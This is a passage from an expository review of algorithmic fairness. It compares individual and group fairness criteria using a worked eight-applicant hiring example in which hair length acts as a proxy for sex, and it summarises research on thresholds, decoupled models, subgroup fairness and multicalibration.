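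This test detects nothing wrong with the hair-length rule, or with any other group-blind rule. A's score is 14.6 whichever sex her record gives.

The Lipschitz condition is more demanding, but a rule with a fixed cut-off almost always violates it for people just above and just below the cut-off, so we would learn little about the effect of hair from a violation there. A fairer test uses the random cut-off for both rules, with the cut-off equally likely to fall anywhere between each rule's lowest and highest scores. In the table, the first rule scores applicants on experience alone. The second adds about 0.227 points for each centimetre of hair, the weight at which the covariance condition in *Fairness Constraints* holds exactly.

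| Applicant | Experience (years) | Hair (cm) | Chance, experience only | Chance, experience and hair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (woman) | 14 | 2 | 92% | 73% |
| B (woman) | 5 | 42 | 17% | 73% |
| C (woman) | 4 | 42 | 8% | 65% |
| D (woman) | 3 | 37 | 0% | 47% |
| E (man) | 15 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| F (man) | 13 | 12 | 83% | 83% |
| G (man) | 12 | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| H (man) | 3 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

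The second rule raises the women's average chance from 29% to 65%, the same as the men's. It achieves exact demographic parity, and A is the only applicant whose chance falls. (The expected number of hires rises from 3.75 to about 5.2, so a firm with a fixed number of places would have to lower other people's chances as well.)

If the similarity measure includes hair length, at the same 0.227 points per centimetre, and again divides by 12, no pair of applicants violates the condition. A and E are one year and ten centimetres apart, a distance of 0.27, and their chances differ by 27 percentage points. Under this measure, A's short hair counts as a real difference between her and the other women, which justifies treating her differently.

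If the measure includes only experience, the same rule fails. A and E are now 0.08 apart, but their chances still differ by 27 points. A and F are also 0.08 apart, and F's chance is about 11 points higher even though A has more experience. The worst violation, which concerns a man, is between D and H. They have the same experience, so they should have the same chance, but D's is 47% and H's is zero.

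A third measure could compare people by their rank within their own group, on the theory that women have had fewer opportunities to gain experience. Dwork and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that affirmative action may treat the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members of the other. A and E would then be identical, and the hair-length rule would fail because it gives A a 73% chance of getting the job and E a 100% chance. The rule based on experience alone would also fail, because it gives B a 17% chance and F an 83% chance even though both rank second in their groups.

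So whether the hair-length rule counts as individually fair depends on how we measure the distance between people. Every rule satisfies the condition under some measure, since we can always define the distance between two people as the difference between the chances the rule gives them. Lipton and colleagues describe the hair-length model as reaching parity "at the cost of individual unfairness". Most people would agree, but only because they already assume that experience matters for the job and hair does not.

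A developer who follows the standard method may never make that assumption. Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain that researchers usually define similarity using all the non-sensitive features, which include hair length. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, compare this kind of individual fairness to traditional colour-blind arguments. Dwork and colleagues' measure, by contrast, can depend on group membership, and a regulator can use it to audit a classifier even if the measure draws on data that the classifier lacks. In their example of talented students, only a measure that includes group membership could treat a minority engineer and a majority economist as alike.

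Even with a measure based on experience, the condition misses part of what is wrong with A's treatment. B, who is in the same group, has nine years less experience than A but a slightly higher chance under the hair-length rule. The condition permits this because A and B are 0.75 apart, so their chances may differ by up to 75 points in either direction. The measure is symmetric, meaning that it reflects how different A and B are but not which of them is better qualified. The condition therefore supports A's complaint about E and F but has no bearing on her complaint about B.

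De Raaij describes a criterion that needs no similarity measure. It requires that nobody prefers another person's chances to their own. This can work for advertising, where people want different things. But all eight applicants want the job, so the firm would have to give them the same chance.

### Matching each woman with a man

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) tried to make the flip test work for group-blind models. They leave a woman's record unchanged and compare her with a similar man, choosing the pairs to minimize the total distance between partners. The same pairing defines the earthmover distance. The test then counts the women the model rejected while accepting their partners, and the women it accepted while rejecting their partners.

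With the original fixed cut-off and 0.3 points per centimetre of hair, one woman among the eight applicants, A, was rejected while her partner E was hired, and one, C, was hired while her partner G was rejected. Black and colleagues prove that with exact pairing, the numbers of women in these two situations are equal whenever demographic parity holds. The difference between the two counts can therefore be zero even when many women are treated differently from their partners, so the size of each count is the useful result.

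They applied the test to a new version of the hair-length simulation with 10,000 women and 10,000 men. The model hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. It rejected 715 women whose partner it hired and hired 1,215 whose partner it rejected, together about 19% of the women. A neural network did the pairing, which introduces some error, but when the researchers ran a similar network on two identical populations, only about 6% of people had a different outcome from their partner, roughly 3% in each direction.

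The 715 rejected women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, so they resemble A. But they had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than the men they were paired with, and Black and colleagues attribute their rejection to that. The 1,215 favoured women had much longer hair and slightly less experience than the men they were paired with. The researchers concluded that the model may discriminate against some men.

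This differs from Lipton and colleagues' emphasis on the women with short hair, and much of the difference comes from how similarity was measured. Black and colleagues paired people on hair and experience together, with equal weight after scaling. The model also gave the two features similar weights, 1.4 for hair and 1.2 for experience. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which people count as similar, and their method works with any measure. Pairing on experience alone would instead have tested whether a woman and a man with comparable experience got the same result.

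### Individually fair classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the condition easier to satisfy. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) study applicants who can improve their features with effort, such as students who take up activities to get into college. They prove that, under conditions that hold for a simple credit score, no fixed threshold can satisfy individual fairness, because two people on either side of it can be arbitrarily similar. They instead choose the threshold at random, limit how concentrated its distribution can be, and use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within that limit.

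They tested this on credit scores for Black and white borrowers and on records of law students. They measured unfairness as the largest ratio, across pairs of people, of the difference in outcomes to the distance between features. On the credit data, random thresholds reduced this ratio from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the law school data, even the mildest version reduced the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.59. The gap between acceptance rates on the credit data stayed at about 36 percentage points, as expected if the groups are far apart in earthmover distance.

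Zuo and Khalili can also reduce that gap by giving each race its own distribution of thresholds, and they report that group and individual fairness improve together. This apparent solution to the conflict depends on including race in the distance between people. Race is recorded as 0 or 1, so two people of different races are always at least 1 apart. Their chances can't differ by more than 1, so the ratio for such a pair can't exceed 1, the limit in these experiments. A Black and a white borrower with the same credit score could therefore receive opposite decisions without exceeding the limit.

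Some differences between measures matter less. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several distance formulas on two simulated tasks and found that the choice had little effect on measured individual fairness in hiring, but more in fraud detection. Changing the formula is a smaller change than deciding whether hair should count at all. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), classifiers trained to be fair under an estimated measure were also fair under the true one, so an imperfect measure can still be useful, provided there is a true one to estimate.

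The scale of a similarity measure matters as well as its contents. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined models that make several kinds of prediction at once, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. Auditors often base the permitted difference between two people's predictions on the distance between those people inside the model under test. A model that spreads people further apart internally then gets a looser limit, and can score as fairer without treating anyone more consistently. Ding and colleagues show that this can change which of two methods scores as fairer, and recommend setting one limit in advance for all methods.

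Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that limiting the difference in predictions for every pair of people is often too strict, since a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a model. They instead score each individual by comparing that person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so a good score does not guarantee that every pair is treated alike.

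This could be more useful than a list of pairs for someone like A. If we count people within two years of experience as similar and weight them equally, her comparison group is herself, E, F and G. Their average chance under the hair-length rule is 83% and hers is 73%, ten percentage points lower. But if hair also counts, at 0.227 points per centimetre, and the limit stays at two points, nobody is close enough to compare with her. Zhao and Ng's method then gives her a discrepancy of zero, the same as for someone who is treated the same as all their neighbours. They warn that the two zeros mean different things, and recommend reporting how many people have no one to compare with.

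## The case for using group membership openly

The hair-length rule rejected applicant A because it used her hair as a sign of her sex, and the sign was misleading. Lipton and colleagues argue that such harm comes from hiding group membership from the model, not from trying to even out acceptance rates. On their view, an employer who wants parity should record applicants' sex, rank women and men separately, and hire from the top of each list.

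If the firm had four jobs to fill and judged quality only by experience, it would hire A and B from the women and E and F from the men.

| Hiring rule | Hired | Women hired | Total experience (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience alone | A, E, F, G | 1 | 54 |
| Experience and hair | B, C, E, F | 2 | 37 |
| Best two women and best two men | A, B, E, F | 2 | 47 |

If the firm uses sex openly to reach parity, A keeps her job. This lowers the total experience of the people hired by seven years, compared with 17 years if the firm relies on hair. Only G, a man with 12 years of experience, is worse off than he would be if the firm hired on experience alone. His place goes to B, who has five years.

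### Why separate thresholds are the most accurate

Suppose an applicant has probability p of being qualified. Accepting them is correct with probability p and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting rather than rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. If we fix how many women and how many men the employer accepts, the expected number of correct decisions is highest when the employer accepts the applicants with the highest p in each group. Any other choice passes over someone for a candidate of the same sex with a lower p, and swapping those two people improves expected accuracy without changing either group's acceptance rate. So whatever the best acceptance rates are, the best rule is a cut-off on p in each group.

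For any group-blind rule that a disparate learning process produces, an open rule can accept the same share of women and the same share of men, choosing from the top of each group's list. Parity is then unchanged, and accuracy is higher unless the two rules accept the same people. Lipton and colleagues prove this for limits on the difference between acceptance rates and for the p-% rule. The theorem covers a single round of decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that enforcing parity can do harm in the long run, and that risk applies to open rules too.

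To find the thresholds, Lipton and colleagues start from the unconstrained model's decisions and change them one at a time, either accepting a woman the model had rejected or rejecting a man it had accepted. They rank the possible changes by how much each narrows the gap per unit of accuracy lost, and make them in that order until the gap is small enough.

In a pool of 100 women and 200 men, where the goal is exactly equal acceptance rates, accepting one more woman narrows the gap by one percentage point and rejecting one more man narrows it by half a point. Accepting a woman with a 40% chance of being qualified lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. Rejecting a man with a 56% chance lowers it by only 0.12, but that is 0.24 per percentage point, so accepting the woman is the better choice even though the man is closer to the original 50% threshold.

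If the groups are equally large and the goal is exact parity, the two thresholds are equally far from one half, such as 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men. This is a special case of Hou and Zhang's moving bar. When the employer knows each applicant's sex, the probability of being a man is always 0 or 1, so every woman gets the lower threshold, including those who resemble men.

### Keeping the women already accepted

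Lipton and colleagues show that the best rule still consists of two thresholds after they add their do-no-harm condition, which protects every woman the unconstrained model accepts. The condition only puts an upper limit on the women's threshold. Under demographic parity, this limit doesn't reduce accuracy, because the most accurate rule never raises the women's threshold above its unconstrained level. Doing so would lose accuracy and widen the gap in acceptance rates. The hair-length rule, by contrast, could not reach parity without rejecting A.

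This protection depends on using the same scores before and after. If the firm also replaces its group-blind score with one that takes sex into account, some women's scores may fall, so the firm has to check whether the condition still holds.

The condition doesn't protect men such as G. He would keep his job if the firm had six places, but using group membership openly would make no difference then, because the hair-length rule would hire the same six people.

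Lipton and colleagues also think thresholds are easier to debate than the settings of a disparate learning process, because a policymaker can see what a cut-off of 0.45 means for an applicant. Thresholds also leave the meaning of the scores intact. A model trained only to estimate the chance that past employers would have hired an applicant may reproduce old prejudices, but it is clear what its scores measure. This becomes unclear once training has changed the scores to meet a fairness condition.

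### Results on admissions and public data

In the master's admissions study, the unconstrained model accepted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The group-blind method raised this to 77.6%, and separate thresholds raised it only slightly more, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy. But 77.6% was the most the group-blind method could achieve on these data, while separate thresholds could reach roughly 100% by losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

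Lipton and colleagues then ran the comparison on five public datasets. The protected feature was gender in the income and credit data and marital status in the other three. Each percentage below is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's. The thresholds give the same accuracy as the group-blind method.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds |
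| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employees leaving | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Group-specific thresholds came close to parity on four of the five datasets. The group-blind method did so only on the marketing data, where it slightly overshot. On the credit data it made the ratio worse and cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to its approximations. Some of the thresholds' advantage therefore comes from the flaws of this particular group-blind method. The theorem guarantees that thresholds can do at least as well as any group-blind method, but it doesn't guarantee a particular margin.

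The table is weaker evidence about harm to individuals. In three of the datasets, a positive prediction means that someone is expected to default or leave, which is not a benefit to that person. Lipton and colleagues also did not count how many people in these datasets lost a favourable prediction. They concede that the theorem assumes the true probabilities are known, whereas real records may be too sparse or unrepresentative to estimate them well.

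### A separate model for each group

Separate thresholds use group membership only after the model has scored everyone. That is too late if a feature means different things in different groups. In the example from *Fairness Through Awareness*, the minority's most talented students study engineering, while the majority's study economics. A score that rewards economics ranks the minority's students in the wrong order, and lowering their threshold mostly admits more of the less talented ones.

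Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give an extreme example in which a single feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. The most accurate linear model that ignores membership classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. Adding membership as an input doesn't solve the problem, because it only lets the model give one group a fixed bonus. The feature still has the same weight for everyone, so no such model beats chance in both groups at once. In the worst case, using one linear classifier for both groups raises the error rate by at least 25 percentage points compared with using a separate one for each group.

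Their alternative, decoupling, trains models separately for each group. For each group, the learning algorithm produces a range of models that accept different numbers of people, each as accurate as possible for the number it accepts. The developer then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss, which is the sum of the errors and a penalty for differences between the groups. The developer therefore has to specify how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference.

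The penalty needs care. Suppose two groups have error rates e₁ and e₂, and the joint loss is

(1 − w)(e₁ + e₂) + w|e₁ − e₂|,

where w is the weight on equality. With error rates of 30% and 10% and a weight of 0.75, the loss is 0.25. If the second group's error rate rises to 30%, the loss falls to 0.15, so the developer would prefer a model that is worse for one group and no better for the other. This can happen whenever w is above one half. Dwork and colleagues compare it to a teacher who closes a gap between two groups of students by deliberately misteaching the stronger group.

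Separate models are also harder to train for small groups, because each model has fewer examples to learn from. Dwork and colleagues let each model also learn from the other group's examples, at a reduced weight. They tested this on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive one. Separate models trained this way improved results on many datasets and worsened them on far fewer. Without the other group's examples, separate models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single model that took the feature as an input.

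A small experiment with photographs is closer to A's situation. Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise suits, using 506 pictures of people in suits, only 44 of them women. The ten women that a single classifier ranked most likely to be wearing a suit included one in a tuxedo and another in a blazer more typical of the men. Using separate classifiers for men and women replaced those two pictures, but adding gender as an input to the single classifier left the ten unchanged. The single classifier seems to have ranked women higher when they looked like the men who made up most of its training examples. Resembling the majority can therefore help a member of the minority when there is no fairness rule, and a group-blind correction can then make the same resemblance a disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues present the experiment only as an anecdote, and both approaches were 94.5% accurate.

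### Does each group prefer its own model?

Using group membership does not automatically benefit every group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed two guarantees. Rationality requires a group's predictions to be at least as accurate as those of a generic model that ignores membership. Envy-freeness requires them to be at least as accurate as those its members would get by claiming to belong to another group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, point out that unless both guarantees hold, some people would get better predictions by lying about their group or refusing to state it.

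They found that ordinary medical models often break these guarantees. In a sleep apnoea screening dataset of 1,152 people, adding age group and sex to the model cut overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 gained most, as their error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

One cause is that developers usually add one correction for sex and another for age, which cannot represent every combination of the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 25 young men and 25 old women have a condition, and 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A generic model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. The best model with the two corrections predicts that everybody except the old men has it. It makes only 24 errors, but all of them are on young women, whom the generic model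 classified correctly.

Adding group membership to a logistic regression in the standard way produced a statistically significant violation in error rate for at least one group in four of six clinical datasets. Training a separate model for each group removed every violation on one dataset, but on another it raised the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no technique that worked everywhere. They recommend testing the available models on each group, including the generic one, and using whichever performs best for that group. This is harder for small groups because smaller gains take more people to confirm. Under the bound they prove, confirming a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

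These guarantees would not necessarily have protected A. They apply to a group's average accuracy, which can improve even as some members end up worse off. They also assume that people want accurate predictions, whereas job applicants want to be hired. The open rule that saved A's job violates envy-freeness if envy is measured by acceptance, because G would have been hired under the women's threshold.

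### Equal scores, unequal decisions

G's complaint is the main objection to using group membership openly. Xu and Strohmer (2024) prove in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that complaints like his are unavoidable when a developer gives both groups the same distribution of scores while changing the scores as little as possible.

For a single numerical score, the smallest adjustment keeps each group's members in their original order. It must use different formulas for women and men, because if one formula worked for both, there would have been no gap to close, as in Divol and Gaucher's proof. So at some score, a woman and a man with the same original score receive different adjusted scores. The distance between them is zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference in their results, even in a looser form that allows differences up to some multiple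 of the distance.

The proof assumes that the adjustment can handle any score from either group and changes scores as little as possible. Without the second condition, giving everyone the same score would satisfy both criteria but be useless.

This result and Divol and Gaucher's theorem about group-blind rules together show that an employer who fully equalises the scores must either change the ranking within a group or treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group. A rule that uses membership openly can keep the ranking within each group, but only by treating equal scores differently across groups.

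Xu and Strohmer use college admissions as an example. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, with women's predicted grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 3.0 and men's from 2.4 to 3.4 (these numbers are invented). The optimal adjustment gives each student the average of the women's and men's predictions at that student's percentile. A woman with a prediction of 2.8 is at the 80th percentile for women, where the matching man has 3.2, so both get 3.0. A man with 2.8 is at the 40th percentile for men, where the matching woman has 2.4, so both get 2.6. Two students who started with the same prediction are now 0.4 apart.

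Going only halfway to parity leaves the two students 0.2 apart, which still breaks the Lipschitz condition. Adding random noise that averages zero to every adjusted score doesn't help either, because their average results still differ.

Xu and Strohmer therefore turn to a looser condition, under which people whose scores differ by less than ε must get results that differ by less than δ. Full parity is guaranteed to satisfy this if nobody's score moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example, the largest move is 0.2. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the developer can adopt full parity, but if δ is 0.3, the guarantee covers only half the distance to parity.

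How much this helps depends on how large a difference people will tolerate. On records of about 20,000 law students, Xu and Strohmer estimated that the largest adjustment to a linear model's predicted grades could be 0.96. Guaranteeing the condition at full parity would then require δ to exceed ε by about 1.9 on the same scale. They tested allowances of 30%, 60% and 90% of the required amount, and each covers the same percentage of the way to parity, as the formula implies. The tests give no reason to think that people would accept a large enough allowance.

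### Two meanings of "similar"

Xu and Strohmer reply that optimal parity does treat similar people similarly, if similarity means having the same position within one's own group. They call this relative similarity. Their definition of individual fairness uses absolute similarity, which compares people by their position in the whole population.

The open rule for the eight applicants satisfies the relative version perfectly. The firm hires A and E, who rank first in their groups, and B and F, who rank second, and it rejects everyone ranked third or fourth. The rule does badly on absolute similarity, since it rejects G and hires B, who has seven years less experience than G.

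This reply explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Relative similarity is a reasonable standard if women have less experience because they had fewer chances to gain it, but G has a strong case if the difference reflects only what the job requires.

Xu and Strohmer also argue that optimal parity addresses the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies, because maximising accuracy requires selecting carefully from every group. Optimal parity does not prevent subset targeting, such as excluding older women.

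### Methods that pursue both criteria

Many researchers have looked for a compromise. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2026, and their tables list 16 works, including one philosophical paper. The most common approach is to train a model to minimise its prediction errors plus two penalties, one for gaps between groups and one for inconsistent treatment of similar people. The developer sets the weight on each penalty, but the reviewers found little guidance on how to choose the weights.

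Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, instead adjust decisions after training. They reason that a group criterion depends only on how many decisions change, so the developer can choose whose to change. For each member of the disadvantaged group in a validation sample, they change the recorded group and measure how much the model's score rises. They mark just enough of the people with the largest rises to bring the ratio of acceptance rates to between 0.8 and 1.25, then train a second model to recognise such people. In use, anyone the second model flags gets the decision they would have received as a member of the advantaged group. All other decisions stay the same.

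Lohia and colleagues compared their method with two others designed only for group criteria. One changes decisions about people near the threshold, and the other, which aims at equalized odds, changes decisions about people picked at random. The tests covered six tasks using data on income, credit and reoffending. Only Lohia and colleagues' method consistently reduced both the gap between groups and the share of people whose decision depended on their recorded group, while keeping accuracy close to the original model's. The method that works near the threshold still produced more equal acceptance rates in five of the six tasks.

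This approach suits models that already take membership as an input. Lohia and colleagues measure individual fairness with a flip test, which checks whether a model's output changes when only the person's group membership is changed. Every group-blind model passes this test, so their method would not have helped A.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the field as still at an early stage. Three datasets (a 1994 US census sample, German credit records and the COMPAS reoffending data) each appear in at least half of the works they list, and only 56% of the works have public code. Some researchers cited in the review doubt that the conflict is inevitable. One proposal would require that similar people receive the same decision and that this decision be correct, which could remove the conflict when it comes from biased data. But developers can only check correctness against recorded outcomes,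 which may contain the same bias. Most of the methods also assume that the developer knows everyone's group during training, which is rarely true in practice, according to the review.

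## The case for keeping group criteria

Some unfair treatment can't be detected from any single decision. Suppose a model gives a woman a 40% chance of doing a job well, a firm hires her anyway, and she does well. Her success doesn't show that the model was wrong, because four in ten people with that score should succeed. But if the firm hires 1,000 women with that score and 600 of them do well, the model underrates women. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, points out that success rates, average scores and error rates are meaningful for groups but not for individuals.

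Group criteria are also practical, because an auditor can check them without making assumptions about the underlying population. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes this as one of the main attractions of such criteria. A test of demographic parity needs only each applicant's group and the decision, and a test of error rates also needs the outcomes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other features, which may be consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought and won't disclose. A test of individual fairness needs every feature that counts towards similarity and a rule for weighing them.

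A test that compares individuals only by their present qualifications can also preserve past disadvantage. Suppose women have less experience than men because employers used to turn them away. A firm that ranks the eight applicants by experience treats everyone consistently and still hires three men and one woman. Comparing any two applicants would not prompt the firm to ask why it hired fewer women.

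### Is there a conflict at all?

Binns accepts this worry about past disadvantage, but argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that it does not favour group criteria over individual ones. Either kind can include or omit a correction for past injustice.

In one of the paper's examples, a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. It could respond by requiring demographic parity, or by using a similarity measure that treats a score of 1500 from that group as equivalent to 1600 from the other. If the college instead believes the gap reflects personal choices, such as how hard people studied, it could compare raw scores. The matching group criterion would be equal calibration, which requires a given predicted chance of success to be equally accurate in both groups.

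| What the gap between groups reflects | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal choices | Similarity based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity based on scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this account, comparing raw scores conflicts with demographic parity because they rest on different beliefs about the gap between groups. Two group criteria can conflict for the same reason. Researchers have shown, for example, that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, could not have both equal calibration and equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

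Binns also questions whether individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model that satisfies it still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it generalises about them as a very small group. Judging each case on its own circumstances may require a person to make the decision.

The example of the eight applicants supports part of this argument. Suppose the firm adds the same number of years to every woman's experience to make up for past discrimination. With no extra years, or with 4.25 (the average gap between the men and the women), it hires A, E, F and G. With eight, B has 13 years to G's 12 and replaces G. The firm hires A in every case, so a disagreement about why women have less experience can't explain why the hair-length rule rejected her. As Binns would expect, the rule rejected her because it is a crude way of reaching parity.

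But the example shows that agreeing on the cause of a gap does not settle which criterion to use. Adding 4.25 years gives the two groups the same average experience but leaves their hiring rates as unequal as before. Binns concedes that people will struggle to agree on the cause, and that under an individual criterion that corrects for injustice, a man could still complain of losing a loan to a less qualified woman.

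### Base rate tracking

Eva makes the stronger claim that group criteria can diagnose bias at least as well as individual ones. The argument relies on a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait the model is meant to predict. If 40% of women and 60% of men are qualified, men's average score should be 20 points higher than women's.

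This requirement means the gap in scores can be neither larger nor smaller than the gap in base rates. The upper limit has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference in two people's treatment to the distance between them. Eva replaces the two people with two groups, and the similarity measure with the gap in base rates. The lower limit has no counterpart in the Lipschitz condition. A pretrial model would violate the lower limit if it gave women and men the same average risk of reoffending when women reoffend much less often.

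Eva prefers the group version because it comes with its own measure of similarity. Two groups are alike for the purpose of predicting a trait to the extent that similar shares of their members have it. To measure similarity between individuals, a developer could train a model to find which features best predict the outcome, but that model would need a fairness test too, and equally accurate models might pick different features. People asked to judge similarity would bring their own biases.

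This is simpler, but it assumes that the base rates can be measured accurately. Missing outcomes for rejected applicants make this hard, and discrimination can distort the outcomes a firm does record. In a lending example from Binns, bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, which makes men look more reliable than they are. Eva answers that a statistical criterion tests a model's predictions, not how people collected the data or use the scores, and that a lender could still favour a disadvantaged group when acting on accurate predictions.

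Eva then compares the two criteria on six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues listed as targets for the Lipschitz condition. Four of them produce much the same statistics: explicit discrimination, discrimination through a proxy, redlining (refusing to serve an area to exclude a racial group), and cutting off a segment of customers in which a group is overrepresented. Base rate tracking detects these four if the groups have similar base rates, and the Lipschitz condition detects them if the similarity measure treats members of the two groups as alike.

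The other two cases are harder for base rate tracking. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately chooses a group's weakest applicants. In reverse tokenism, a firm rejects a well-qualified member of the advantaged group so that it can point to that person when others complain. In both cases the firm can swap the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, which leaves the group's average unchanged.

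Eva concedes this and offers three replies. First, the Lipschitz condition has no real advantage until somebody supplies a good similarity measure. Second, a swap within a group is unfair to a person but not necessarily to the group. Third, if a firm swapped many qualified people with unqualified ones, it would violate other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration.

We can test the reply about other group criteria on the hair-length rule. Suppose again that all the applicants except D and H would do the job well, and that the firm uses the rule to hire B, C, E and F. Three-quarters of each group are qualified and the firm hires half of each group, so base rate tracking holds if we count a hire as a score of 1 and a rejection as 0. Equalized odds holds too, as before. In each group, everyone the firm hires is qualified, and so are half of the people it rejects. The groups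 match on all these measures, so the measures don't show what happened to A.

Group criteria can detect large-scale swaps between qualified and unqualified people, but they can miss swaps among qualified people, which a proxy can easily cause. The Lipschitz condition does better here only if someone has already decided that experience counts and hair doesn't. Eva offers base rate tracking as a necessary condition for fairness, not as a sufficient one.

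### Checking many overlapping subgroups

One way to improve group criteria is to apply them to smaller groups. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for both, even though it rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

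Their remedy, subgroup fairness, limits the following product for every subgroup on a chosen list:

subgroup's share of the population × difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate

Black women are a quarter of this population, and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so multiplying their share by the gap gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For women as a whole, the product is zero. A similar formula applies to error rates.

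The list can't include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict it to subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define using protected attributes such as race and sex. The list can still be very long, since twenty yes-or-no attributes can define more than a million combinations.

An auditor can search the list by training a second model to predict the firm's decisions from protected attributes alone, which avoids checking each subgroup in turn. If the predictions are accurate enough, the model's rule identifies a subgroup with an unusually high or low acceptance rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do, no method can do this quickly in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

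One way to train a fair model is to alternate between a learner and an auditor. The learner trains a classifier, and the auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation. The learner then adds a penalty for that subgroup and trains again. After many rounds, the final rule picks at random from the classifiers the learner has produced.

They tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups using 18 attributes, mostly related to race. At one extreme, the model's error rate was about 12%, with a violation of 0.025 in the worst subgroup the auditor found. At the other, the violation disappeared and the error rate rose to about 21%. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time. The records describe communities rather than individuals, and the researchers measured these results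 on the training data.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often satisfied a criterion for each protected attribute separately but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes. It recommends auditing these combinations as well as running the standard group tests.

This doesn't automatically help A, because Kearns and colleagues define subgroups by protected attributes, and hair length is not normally one of them. Even if the firm adds it, the subgroup may be too small for its treatment to exceed the limit. Suppose short-haired women make up 2.5% of applicants, and the firm rejects all of them while accepting half of applicants overall. The subgroup's share of applicants times the gap in acceptance rates is 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125. A limit of 0.01 would rule this out, but a limit of 0.02 would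 allow it.

### Multicalibration

Equal acceptance rates can also be the wrong goal for a subgroup. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) returns to the example of the minority whose strongest students choose engineering while the majority's strongest choose business. Minority applicants are better qualified than majority applicants in engineering, and less qualified in business. Requiring equal acceptance rates within each subject would be unfair to good applicants from both groups.

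One proposal, multicalibration, is to check whether predictions are accurate in each subgroup. A model is calibrated for a group if about 60% of the members it gives a 60% chance succeed, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is too weak a requirement when the group is large. If half the members of a group are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, a model that gives them all a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores everything that distinguishes them. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, for every subgroup on a list. Unlike the subgroups in Kearns and colleagues' method, these can depend on any recorded feature, including experience and hair length.

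The algorithm starts by giving everyone a 50% chance. It then takes the members of a listed subgroup who currently have roughly the same score and compares that score with the share of them who succeed. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, it moves all their scores by that difference. It repeats this for each subgroup and score until nothing needs correcting. The process has to end because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount.

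Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women a 60% chance of doing a job well, and 600 of them would. Fifty of the women have short hair and long experience, and 48 of those 50 would do well. If that subgroup is on the list, the algorithm raises their scores to 96%. With a tolerance of five points, it doesn't change the scores of the other 950 women, because 58% of them would do well.

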